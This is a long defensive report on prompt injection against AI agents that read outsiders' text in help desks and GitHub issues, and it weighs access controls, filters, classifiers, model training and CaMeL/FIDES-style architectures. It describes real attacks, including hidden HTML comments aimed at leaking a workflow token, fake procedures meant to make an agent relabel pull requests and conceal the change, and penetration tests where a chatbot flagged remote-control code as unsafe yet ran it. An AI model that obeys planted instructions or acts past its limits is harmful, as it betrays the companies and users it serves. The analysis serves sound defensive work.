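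The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that uses pooled donations to reward people who find flaws in open-source software, stopped taking submissions. AI had helped people find flaws faster than projects could check and fix them, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), which adds that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March.

The pause ended rewards at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Node.js has no bounty budget of its own but still accepts reports. It has also introduced a requirement based on Signal, HackerOne's score for the quality of a person's earlier reports.

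These organisations were trying to save their reviewers' time, so we can learn little about prompt injection from their experience. A bounty programme can discourage careless reports by not paying for them, but this doesn't deter someone who plants an instruction for an agent, because they weren't expecting payment from the project.

### GitHub's controls

GitHub has long let maintainers set temporary interaction limits, usually to calm a heated discussion or stop a wave of spam. In 2026 it added permanent settings, some of which close a repository to outsiders almost completely.

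| Control | Introduced | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction limits | Before 2026 | Temporarily limit comments, issues and pull requests to established accounts, earlier contributors or collaborators |
| Disable pull requests | February 2026 | Nobody can open a pull request or see the existing ones |
| Restrict pull requests | February 2026 | Only collaborators can open one |
| Limit open pull requests | June 2026 | Limits how many people without write access can have open |
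| Restrict issues | June 2026 | Only collaborators with write access can open one |

Maintainers had complained about the time they spent on low-effort contributions. In a comment that GitHub highlighted and IT Brief repeated, a commenter asked how much time a maintainer should give to work that its author had spent no time on. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reports that the popularity of the February controls encouraged GitHub to extend them from pull requests to issues.

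Restricting pull requests saves maintainers time but would have prevented few of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census, because nearly all of them were in issues. GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) describes a much stronger defence, because the setting also stops outsiders from creating issues indirectly, such as through Copilot. The setting applies only to new issues, so outsiders can presumably still comment on old ones unless the project limits comments too.

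This setting would have stopped almost every outsider in the census. Thirty of the 43 attacks came from accounts that didn't own the repository, and Nakibly and Babo found that at least 29 of those accounts had no association with the project. But it would also have blocked every user with a genuine bug to report, and on GitHub those users far outnumber the attackers.

### Help desks that require registration

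Without closing its queue to outsiders, a help desk can require people to register or confirm an address before staff see their request. Zendesk recommends registration to reduce spam, and its 2026 email check has a similar purpose. Nobody seems to have published figures from before and after such a change, so its effect on honest customers is mostly guesswork. Some companies think even one click is too much, as shown by Tommy12's complaint about burdening customers with another email.

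What a business loses by closing a support queue to outsiders depends on who needs help. An internal IT desk loses nothing by admitting only employees, since it serves nobody else. The furniture shop could ask existing customers to sign in before discussing an order, and most of them would probably manage. If it required everyone to sign in, it would lose questions from people who hadn't bought anything yet. It would also need another route for customers who couldn't get into their accounts, and that route would have to accept untrusted input.

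Registration helps more clearly when the agent has to act for a particular person, because it makes posing as another customer harder. It doesn't affect what a registered person can write.

### What an identity check can't show

Identity checks work best against people who need many accounts, such as spammers. Someone planting an instruction for an agent may need only one account and one post, so they can put more effort into getting an account that looks respectable.

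In the GitHub census, the median attacking account was 2.8 years old. Of the 35 attacks whose accounts could still be checked, only two came from accounts in their first month, so a one-month block on new accounts would have stopped very few. A longer block could also fail, because a criminal can buy or steal an old account.

A person's record is better evidence than the age of their account. Stenberg's list of what he wanted from a reporting system included limits on how often someone could submit and how new their account could be, and he expected curl to need some form of reputation score eventually. A score like HackerOne's Signal would make it harder for banned people to start again, but it would also disadvantage newcomers, who make up most of curl's reporters. Stenberg told an audience in February that every way of limiting reports makes it harder to submit a good one.

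Even a complete and accurate identity check doesn't keep out dishonest customers. The furniture shop may know a buyer's name, address and bank card, and the buyer may still want a refund they aren't owed. The job applicants who hid instructions in their résumés gave their real names, because they wanted the job. Knowing who someone is can help the shop refuse further orders or try to recover the money, but only after the agent has read the message.

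Honest customers and partners can also lose control of their accounts, like the partner whose mailbox the criminal used in Waizel and colleagues' second scenario. A trusted account is more useful to a thief if the company's agents follow trusted people's instructions with fewer precautions. So a company that uses identity to decide what an agent may do for someone has to consider what a thief could do with that person's account.

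### Access rights and influence

Permissions inside the company's tools control who may read or change a record, but not whose words may influence an agent with more rights than the writer. For that reason, stricter permissions aren't a better answer than checking who people are.

When a stranger's ticket leads to a false refund, the furniture shop's software checks whether the stranger may create a ticket, whether the agent may read it, and whether the agent may issue a refund. It correctly allows all three. It never checks whether the stranger may cause a refund, because the request reaches the payment system from the agent, with the agent's authority. This is Hardy's confused deputy again. Someone auditing the shop's permissions could find every setting exactly as the shop intended.

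An attack on one of Microsoft's Azure cloud repositories shows the same gap. In August 2026 someone filed three issues containing a fake procedure meant to make the project's sorting agent relabel a different pull request and conceal the change. Outsiders can't change labels, but they can file issues, and the agent that reads issues can change labels. Nobody recorded what the project's own agent did. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attack offline, GPT-5.6 Luna applied the labels the attacker wanted.

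Stricter rules on who can read what have a similar weakness. PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI broke no such rules, because the victim was allowed to read both the private note and the attacker's message.

Limiting an agent's permissions still matters, since an agent that can't issue refunds can't be talked into issuing one. But a company can limit permissions without restricting who writes to it.

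### Text that stays after a surface closes

Maintainers and support staff often close suspicious issues and tickets, but the text stays readable. Two attacks posted to OpenAI's Codex repository in early April 2026 were still there on 10 November. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could read them long after people had stopped paying attention.

A company that restricts new submissions still has to deal with the old ones. Limiting issues to collaborators doesn't remove what strangers wrote before the change. Turning off pull requests hides them from everyone, but according to GitHub's *Disabling pull requests*, the earlier ones come back if the project enables them again. A company that closes a surface because of an attack should also delete the attacker's text, or at least remove it from what its agents can search. It may want to keep a copy for investigators somewhere the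 agents can't reach.

### More text, much of it machine-written

People and software created 18.9 million public issues and pull requests on GitHub in June 2026 and 29.4 million in September, an increase of 55 percent. These totals include submissions by projects' own members, so they don't show how much outsiders' submissions grew.

AI probably explains part of the increase, but we found no measurement of its share for GitHub as a whole. The nearest figure is for a single project, curl. Its maintainer, Stenberg, writes that it received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months and judges from their wording, length and detail that AI was involved in "every single one". His figure includes both reports that people used AI to tidy up and reports where an agent did nearly all the work. People who look for security flaws also probably use AI more than those who report ordinary bugs.

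A project could measure its own share of agent-written pull requests more directly. Fleet, a company that makes device-management software, puts a hidden request in its pull request form asking any agent that fills it in to name its tool and model. The agent complied in the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined. Counting these answers would give a minimum for that share, since some agents would ignore the request and some people would delete it.

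Stenberg rejects some people's advice to ignore anything made with AI. He says the reports describe real problems, and that leaving a vulnerability unfixed because a machine found it would betray curl's users. He also says nearly all the invented reports have disappeared since spring 2026. The new ones are typically accurate but run to hundreds of lines, and they arrive at four to five times the 2024 rate. A filter that rejected machine-written reports would now discard many accurate ones.

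A team that receives more submissions than it can read may shut outsiders out or have an agent do the reading. If it uses an agent, more outside text reaches a model and people check less of it. Long reports make this worse, because a person who reads only the agent's summary won't see an instruction buried in the middle.

Machine-written reports can also make it unclear who wrote a text. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities that its AI had found. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, filed each one as a GitHub issue, partly with a script. GitHub therefore shows him as the author, though Anthropic's model wrote most of the words.

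Nobody meant any harm, and 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, including five that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities. But one report was completely wrong and recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw the report warned about. curl's maintainers reviewed the reports themselves and rejected the change, but a coding agent that trusted issues filed by the lead developer might have made it.

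### Agents that don't need outsiders' text

A company needs to hear from strangers, which is a reason to keep these surfaces open but not a reason to let every agent read them. Many agents never need outside text. An agent that drafts release notes can work from changes the team has already merged, and one that answers questions about holiday allowances needs only the staff handbook. Cutting these agents off from the support queue would barely affect their work, and strangers could still write to the people and agents whose job is to answer them.

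Some surfaces don't need input from outsiders. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) recommends turning off pull requests for mirrors, which are copies of code maintained elsewhere, and for code that a company publishes only for others to read. A company that supports its customers through a help desk may also have no use for GitHub issues from strangers, so it can restrict who can open them and tell people where to write instead.

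Separating outside text from internal text is easiest when a tool already keeps them apart. The furniture shop can put customers' emails in a private chat channel, or collect browser errors in a separate Sentry project, and then exclude both from its internal agents' searches. Separation is harder in a bug tracker, where a customer's complaint may sit in the same project as the team's own plans, under an employee's name. The shop would have to separate the two as text comes in, for example by having integrations create issues in their own project. Even then, an employee could paste a customer's words into the wrong place.

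Some staff would lose useful information. For example, a developer whose assistant can't see customers' tickets can't use it to find out how many people have reported the same fault. The shop could let an employee look up the tickets when needed, which takes a few minutes each time, and limit the assistant's access the rest of the time.

Closing these surfaces to outsiders doesn't work for support agents, issue-sorting agents or reviewers of outside code, because their job is to read text from strangers. Attackers on GitHub target issue-sorting agents most often.

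## Can the text be cleaned, or the model trained to ignore instructions in it?

When an agent's job is to read strangers' text, its owner can still try to remove planted instructions before the agent sees them, or use a model that is better at ignoring them.

### Removing text that people can't see

Most agents receive an issue's Markdown source, which can contain text that people don't see on the formatted page. In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary crash report for Google's Gemini CLI. Nakibly and Babo found that its source also contained an HTML comment, invisible on the page, with instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues. Following those instructions would have exposed the workflow's GitHub token.

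The simplest remedy is to delete HTML comments before the agent reads the text. When Nakibly and Babo did this in their replay of the 43 census attacks, no model followed the attackers' instructions, not even GPT-5.6 Luna, which had obeyed eight without the filter. But they had searched issues and pull requests only for HTML comments, so the filter was bound to remove every attack in the replay. The replay didn't test it against instructions in plain view, like Khan's issue title, or text hidden in other ways.

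There are several other ways to hide text. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, used a different piece of Markdown formatting that left only blank space on the page. Writers can also use invisible characters or match the text's colour to the background. A filter that removed all of these would also damage some ordinary text. Nakibly and Babo decoded the invisible characters in 1,777 READMEs and found that nearly all were legitimate parts of emoji, Persian or Arabic spelling, and the like. Deleting them everywhere could garble a Persian-speaking customer's ticket.

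Deleting every HTML comment also removes notes that projects rely on, such as a request that an AI reviewer write in Japanese. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text that outsiders wrote and keeping what the project's own members and bots wrote. Their figures on who posted the hidden text support this.

| Account that posted the text | Attacks | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, member or collaborator | 6 | 1,413 |
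| Contributor | 0 | 630 |
| No association with the project | 29 | 66 |
| The project's own bot or app | 0 | 53 |
| Deleted or unavailable | 8 | 76 |

Removing hidden text from accounts with no association to the repository would have stopped 29 attacks but also removed 66 other notes. Most of the attacks it would have missed were eleven bait issues that one person filed in their own repositories, so an agent working in a stranger's repository can't assume the owner is trustworthy.

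It is less clear what to do about contributors. None of them posted an attack, but the contributor label is easy to earn. GitHub also gives it to members of an organisation who keep their membership private, so a filter that removed all contributors' text would delete notes from people who run the project. A list of named accounts would be more reliable than the label.

Any author filter has to identify who actually wrote the text. Template text appears under the contributor's name, so the filter would have to compare hidden text with the project's templates before deleting it. If a trusted bot relayed a stranger's words, as the Discord game bot did, the filter would make the worse mistake of keeping them.

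Help desks have an easier job because customers write most of what arrives, and a company has little reason to pass an AI agent any text in their messages that staff can't see. The company could remove all of this hidden text, ideally before an integration copies the ticket into a bug tracker without the customer's name.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a model that reads each incoming text and estimates whether it contains an injection. Other software can then block the text or alert a person. A classifier can catch instructions in plain view, which a filter for hidden text cannot. A company can also add a classifier without changing the model behind its agent.

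When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches every attack and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless texts. On the 142.7 million items in the GitHub census, it would raise about 142,700 false alarms while finding the 43 known attacks, so roughly one alarm in 3,300 would be real. Even with ten times as many attacks, only about one in 330 would be real.

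A company screens only its own queue, however, and attacks may be much more common there.

| Where the classifier runs | Items per known attack | False alarms per attack, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All of the GitHub census | 3.3 million | 3,300 |
| Google's Gemini CLI repository | 7,200 | 7 |
| Résumés with explicit instructions | 1,400 | 1.4 |

A maintainer of Gemini CLI could reasonably check eight alarms to find one attack. A help desk that receives 1,000 tickets a day would get about one false alarm, which is little work for an employee to check. But if the classifier blocked tickets automatically, about one honest customer a day would get no answer.

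The 0.1 percent figure may be optimistic for these surfaces, because legitimate tickets and bug reports contain the kinds of text a classifier flags. Customers ask the company to do things, and bug reports include commands that reproduce a fault, logs full of messages from other software, and sometimes samples of an attack. In Nakibly and Babo's early keyword search, 29 of the 116 false alarms were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted malicious text. A language model also misclassified some legitimate notes because of their tone, and 101 of the 1,019 texts it labeled as attacks were projects' instructions to their own agents.

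Sometimes the text doesn't show whether a request is legitimate. A ticket might ask the furniture shop to cancel an order and send the confirmation to a new email address. It could come from a customer who has changed her address or from someone impersonating her. The wording might be identical in both cases, so a classifier strict enough to block the impostor would also block the customer.

Blocking known attack phrases causes fewer false alarms but is easy to get around. David C warns against relying on this because there are endless ways to reword an attack. He also tells buyers to be suspicious of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

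### Attackers who adapt

The false-alarm calculation assumed that the classifier caught every attack. Developers often measure how many it catches with a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, against attackers who adapted in this way. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

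In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly tries a text, scores the system's response and uses the score to improve the next attempt. In some tests, another language model did this automatically. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. They compared the two methods on a subset of scenarios, where the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

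Four of the 12 defences were classifiers placed around another model. The automated search got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent. Many of the successful texts looked like routine business notes. Nasr and colleagues write that the classifiers couldn't have flagged these without raising many more false alarms, and that combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem.

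These attackers had plenty of computing power, and their search received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger filing a ticket usually has neither advantage. But three of the four classifiers aren't proprietary, so an attacker who knew which one a company used could practise on a copy. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, since they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. Classifiers may be able to block many of the attacks on GitHub, because the attackers often posted an instruction once and left it there.

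### Marking outside text as data

A developer can leave suspicious text in place and tell the model which parts of its input to distrust. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest and instructs the model to give the trusted text more weight. David C cites research at Microsoft showing that such marking makes injection harder. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads it last. Both methods take little effort, and neither requires anyone to recognise an attack.

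Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but an automated search for better wording succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against each method. People in the competition also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

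Attackers often presented the malicious action as a step needed to finish the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't help much against this, because the model can follow the attacker while still working on the task. The markers are also just text the model has to interpret, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its label.

Marking an issue as data to ignore doesn't work when the issue describes the agent's task. Marking it as an outsider's request is more accurate, but the model still has to decide which parts to accept. In a private bug tracker, the connector may also be unable to identify which text to mark.

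### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. The operator's rules come first, then the user's request, and text from a connector has no authority of its own. The model trains on examples in which outside text contradicts the user, and it learns to carry on with the user's task.

Two published methods of training models to ignore planted instructions did badly against adaptive attackers. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96 percent of the time. Their attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried. In most of their attempts against these defences, the planted text was written to look like a message from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks teaches a model to resist little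 beyond those attacks. Research on image recognition suggests that training works better when developers keep generating new attacks against the model as it learns.

Ranking also fails if the software around the model assigns the wrong rank, as it did with the instruction files that Isbarov and colleagues put in outsiders' pull requests. A model that followed the ranking perfectly would still have obeyed those files, so developers have to fix the software that chooses what to load.

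### How well models resisted in 2026

AI companies have also trained their commercial models to resist injection, and the newest models resist it much better than earlier ones. The most detailed figures are in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

One test used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other AI developers, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The attacks aimed at serious harm, such as stealing private data, deleting files or moving money. The organisers chose attacks that had worked on several models. Single attempts succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family. Success rates were considerably higher when the attacker could make 15 attempts.

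| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran the comparison, so it had an interest in the outcome. It tested its own models without extra safeguards, and its rivals' models through public services that may have had such safeguards. Any effect of this difference would favour the rivals.

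GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed none of the 43 attacks in the GitHub replay, which Nakibly and Babo had found in use, but the stronger attacks in this test had a 30 percent chance of succeeding against it within 15 attempts. A model that resists the attacks people currently post on GitHub can still be vulnerable to someone who makes more effort.

Anthropic ran three further tests with attackers who had refined their texts against the test scenarios. The first two tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan. The figures below are for models using extended thinking, meaning they reason at length before acting.

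| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 7.03% of attempts; 23 scenarios | 0.56%; 13 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | 200 | 7.14%; 7 scenarios | 0.54%; 1 scenario | 0.25%; 1 scenario |
| Using a web browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | 31.5%; 81 scenarios | 3.70%; 11 scenarios | 0%; none |

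Attacks succeeded about a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. In coding, fewer than one attempt in 150 worked, but the attack tool still broke a third of the scenarios within 200 attempts. The tool had refined its coding attacks against earlier models, so an attacker who refined them against Opus 5 itself might do better.

Anthropic describes these conditions as generous to the attacker, because outsiders usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This argument is more convincing for a private help desk than for GitHub, where attackers can read a project's workflow files and rebuild its agent in their own repository.

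In the browser test, safeguards around the model reduced successful attacks more than changing the model did. Anthropic's auto mode, which uses one classifier to inspect what the agent reads and another to block dangerous actions, cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5 percent to 0.08 percent. Checking actions avoids some of the difficulty with tickets, since a payment to a stranger can look suspicious even when the request for it sounded routine. However, Nasr and colleagues beat other classifiers by letting attackers tune their texts against them, and Anthropic doesn't report testing auto mode that way.

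A model's resistance in one setting does not reliably predict its resistance in another. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in the coding test, but without safeguards, 29.7 percent of the browser attacks succeeded against it. None of the three tests reproduces a support queue, and a company that builds its own support agent on one of these models may not get the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

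Buyers have little basis for comparing suppliers' resistance to prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of use, and most of its tests measured how results changed as the number of attempts grew. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 gave one score for known attacks through connectors. Google published no injection test for the Gemini 3 models. OpenAI tested the setting most relevant to help desks and bug trackers, but a single score for known attacks is weak evidence of how a model would handle a persistent attacker.

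Repeated attempts make a prompt injection more likely to succeed. On a benchmark that Anthropic has since retired, a single strong attack attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would have been 99 percent. The lower result suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently. Reading a planted message repeatedly may therefore be less dangerous than this calculation implies, though it still adds to the risk.

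### Whether the flaw can be fixed

David C, in a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects classifiers, marking and training to make attacks less likely but not to remove the risk, because none of them gives a model a built-in distinction between instructions and data. He writes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

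He also worries that companies are now adding language models to their products the way developers added SQL databases to websites, before most had protected against injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

Recent progress seriously challenges this view. Opus 5, released about two months after Opus 4.8, was far more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the failure of every attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. A company can use a tool without a mathematical guarantee that it is safe, just as it already employs people whom criminals sometimes deceive. If attacks succeed rarely enough and classifiers catch most of the rest, the remaining losses could be smaller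 than the cost of doing the work by hand.

That argument is persuasive where each successful attack does little damage. If one malicious ticket in 500 tricks the furniture shop's agent into a small refund, the shop can treat the loss as it treats shoplifting. The argument is much weaker where one success would be a disaster, as with an agent that can reach a software company's publishing keys. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with attackers breaking about 2 percent of similar scenarios, and people will keep inventing attacks that the test didn't include. A low average rate doesn't contradict David C's claim that nobody can rule out a success.

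### What a person agrees to when starting an agent

Many products add a human check in case the model fails. An employee starts the agent or approves its work, and the designers assume that this person will notice an attack. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research ran penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) on two commercial agent systems and found this assumption in one of them.

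The first system was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. A developer started it by adding a special tag to an issue. One or more AI agents then read the issue and its comments, looked through a copy of the code and suggested a fix. If the developer added a second tag, the assistant also wrote the code, which a person could review before accepting.

The testers showed that an outsider who could only view the code and file issues could influence the repair. The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code, but when the two conflicted, it often relied on the issue. A false error report could get it to change its copy of the code to match the reported fault, and it then based its recommendation on the altered copy. The assistant also posted detailed comments when an attack failed, so an attacker could have practised in a private repository before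 trying a real target.

From there the testers reached the computers that ran the assistant. The assistant's developers had limited it to a list of approved commands and banned some of their options, but the testers used little-known features of those commands to run other programs and take control of the assistant's environment. That environment had access to stored copies of other repositories that used the service. The company's monitoring didn't raise an alarm because the activity came from one of its own trusted systems.

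When the testers asked what protection had been in place, the development team said that a user who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the tag was weak evidence of consent, because the developer had seen only the formatted issue, while the assistant received the source, including instructions the testers had hidden. Even if the developer had seen all the text, asking for a bug fix doesn't mean agreeing to let a stranger run programs on the company's servers.

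The second system let customers design their own chatbots and give them tools that ran code. The testers acted as customers, so this test involved no planted text and no employee's approval, but it does show that a model can't be relied on to refuse unsafe requests. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the system, the model flagged the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also bypass the model by using a feature for testing new tools.

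Eykholt and colleagues give no success rates. The first assistant ran on open models from 2025, which were probably easier to deceive than today's best models. They also had access to the assistant's code, which they say sped up their work but wasn't necessary. A newer model might have refused more of the instructions, but the developer still wouldn't have seen the hidden text.

A better approval step would show the reviewer exactly the text the agent will receive. Removing outsiders' hidden text first would make this practical, since few people will read raw Markdown for every bug report. The reviewer would still have to judge whether a plausible error log is genuine. In the first test, even the assistant's comparison of the log with the real code did not settle this.

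## What limits the damage when outsiders can still write?

Filters and better models both let some planted instructions through. A designer can therefore assume the agent will sometimes obey an outsider, and restrict what the outsider gains when it does.

### Rights that match the trigger

Least privilege is the old security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. For agents, it works best when a company applies it to each trigger separately. The hidden text in the July 2026 Gemini CLI issue targeted a duplicate-finding agent that had a shell, a tool for running commands, and a GitHub token. An agent can compare issues without either. If ordinary software fetched the issues and the agent only returned a list of issue numbers, hidden text could at worst produce a wrong list.

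An agent that a stranger's issue can start should therefore have no secrets, no shell and only the write action its task needs, such as adding a label from a fixed list. An agent that only maintainers can start needs nearly the same limits, because when a maintainer assigns it to a stranger's issue, it still reads text the stranger wrote.

Companies often use one login for many tasks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent started by a stranger's ticket is acting at least partly for that stranger.

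The limits also have to cover storage that agents share. Cline's sorting agent had no publishing keys, but it shared a cache with a workflow that did. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* addresses a similar risk in agents' saved memory by keeping a separate branch for each level of trust, so an agent working from strangers' text can't leave notes for a more trusted one.

### Meta's Rule of Two

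Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run unless a person approves its actions or the company has another reliable way to check them. The rule also covers a false refund, because [C] includes changing state.

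Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that a spammer tries to turn against its owner. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It could work in a test environment with no real data, which removes [B]. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts [C]. A help desk can't remove [A] without giving up its purpose, so it has to limit [B], [C] or both.

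An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent browses the web first, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The planted text may still be in its context window, but the agent can't send anything out. Under Meta's definition of [C], it should also lose the ability to change the internal systems.

The rule is easy to use in a design review, but it is coarse. An agent that sorts public issues and changes labels has [A] and [C] without [B], so it passes. The fake procedure filed in Microsoft's Azure repository could still get such an agent to apply the wrong labels. Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences and doesn't cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. A designer therefore has to check what each label does. If a label starts a software release, the labelling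 system is sensitive and the agent has all three properties.

### Separating the reader from the actor

The Rule of Two treats an agent as one unit, but a designer can also divide it. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops this idea. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an assistant that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting:

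1. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the chat messages. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a record of where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls this record a capability, although it is a label on data and not, like Hardy's capabilities, a reference that grants access to a file.
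5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in code checks the record and allows or refuses the action.

Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel asking for private files to be forwarded. The program has no step for forwarding files, and the quarantined model can't add one. But the message might still cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run its planned steps with the stranger as the recipient, which is why CaMeL also needs the policy check.

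An attacker can also exploit an agent without giving it any instructions, by supplying a value that the agent will use. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains the attacker's bank account number. An agent that pays the invoice sends money to the attacker while doing what its user asked.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but in a support queue, requests come from outsiders. A developer who gave CaMeL the ticket as the user's request would let an outsider determine its plan. The trusted request has to be the company's own standing instruction for handling tickets.

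### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. FIDES relies on information-flow control, which labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either source was, and only people who could read both sources may read it.

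If the planner read an untrusted email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Costa and colleagues describe how an agent could check three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to a calendar:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES puts the untrusted text in variables.
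2. A quarantined model reads the emails and reports whether they contain a meeting request. It can answer only yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a fixed format, which FIDES stores in another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The policy has to let an untrusted yes or no influence the calendar. An attacker could create a bogus meeting, but a yes or no can't carry instructions for the planner to do something else. A stricter policy could also block untrusted meeting details, but then the agent couldn't do this task.

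*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) says that information-flow systems often relax their guarantees with such exceptions to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine exactly where they do so. FIDES, for instance, controls direct flows of data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about the private data that influenced its choices.

### The cost in completed tasks

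Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. The figures below are for GPT-4o, an old model. The completion rates are averages across the four areas without attacks, and the attack counts exclude cases the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
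| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

Policy checks stopped every attack that broke the policies, with or without the rest of FIDES. Hiding text in variables recovered some of the work lost to the checks. FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with the same checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. The tests left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which few AgentDojo tasks needed.

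Many of the remaining failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

Later defenses still reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. Girrens and Wang's SPA writes the whole plan before any tool runs, uses labels to check every flow of data in it, and refuses the task if a check fails. They tested it on 949 AgentDojo attacks with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. With advance planning but no label checks, four attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53.0 percent of ordinary tasks. Adding the label checks stopped those four attacks but cut completed tasks to 29.0 percent.

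That looks like a poor trade-off, but the test probably understates the value of the checks. Most of the attacks in it were meant to change the agent's plan, which planning in advance already prevents. Without the checks, an attacker who focused on changing values, such as the account number on an invoice, might succeed more often.

SPA also handles text that an agent saves for later. If the agent stores an invoice on Monday, SPA gives Tuesday's planner a record that the invoice exists but not its contents, and keeps the untrusted label attached. This would suit a help desk, where an agent may return to the same ticket for weeks. But on tasks spread over several requests, the label checks reduced completion from 62.5 to 35.3 percent.

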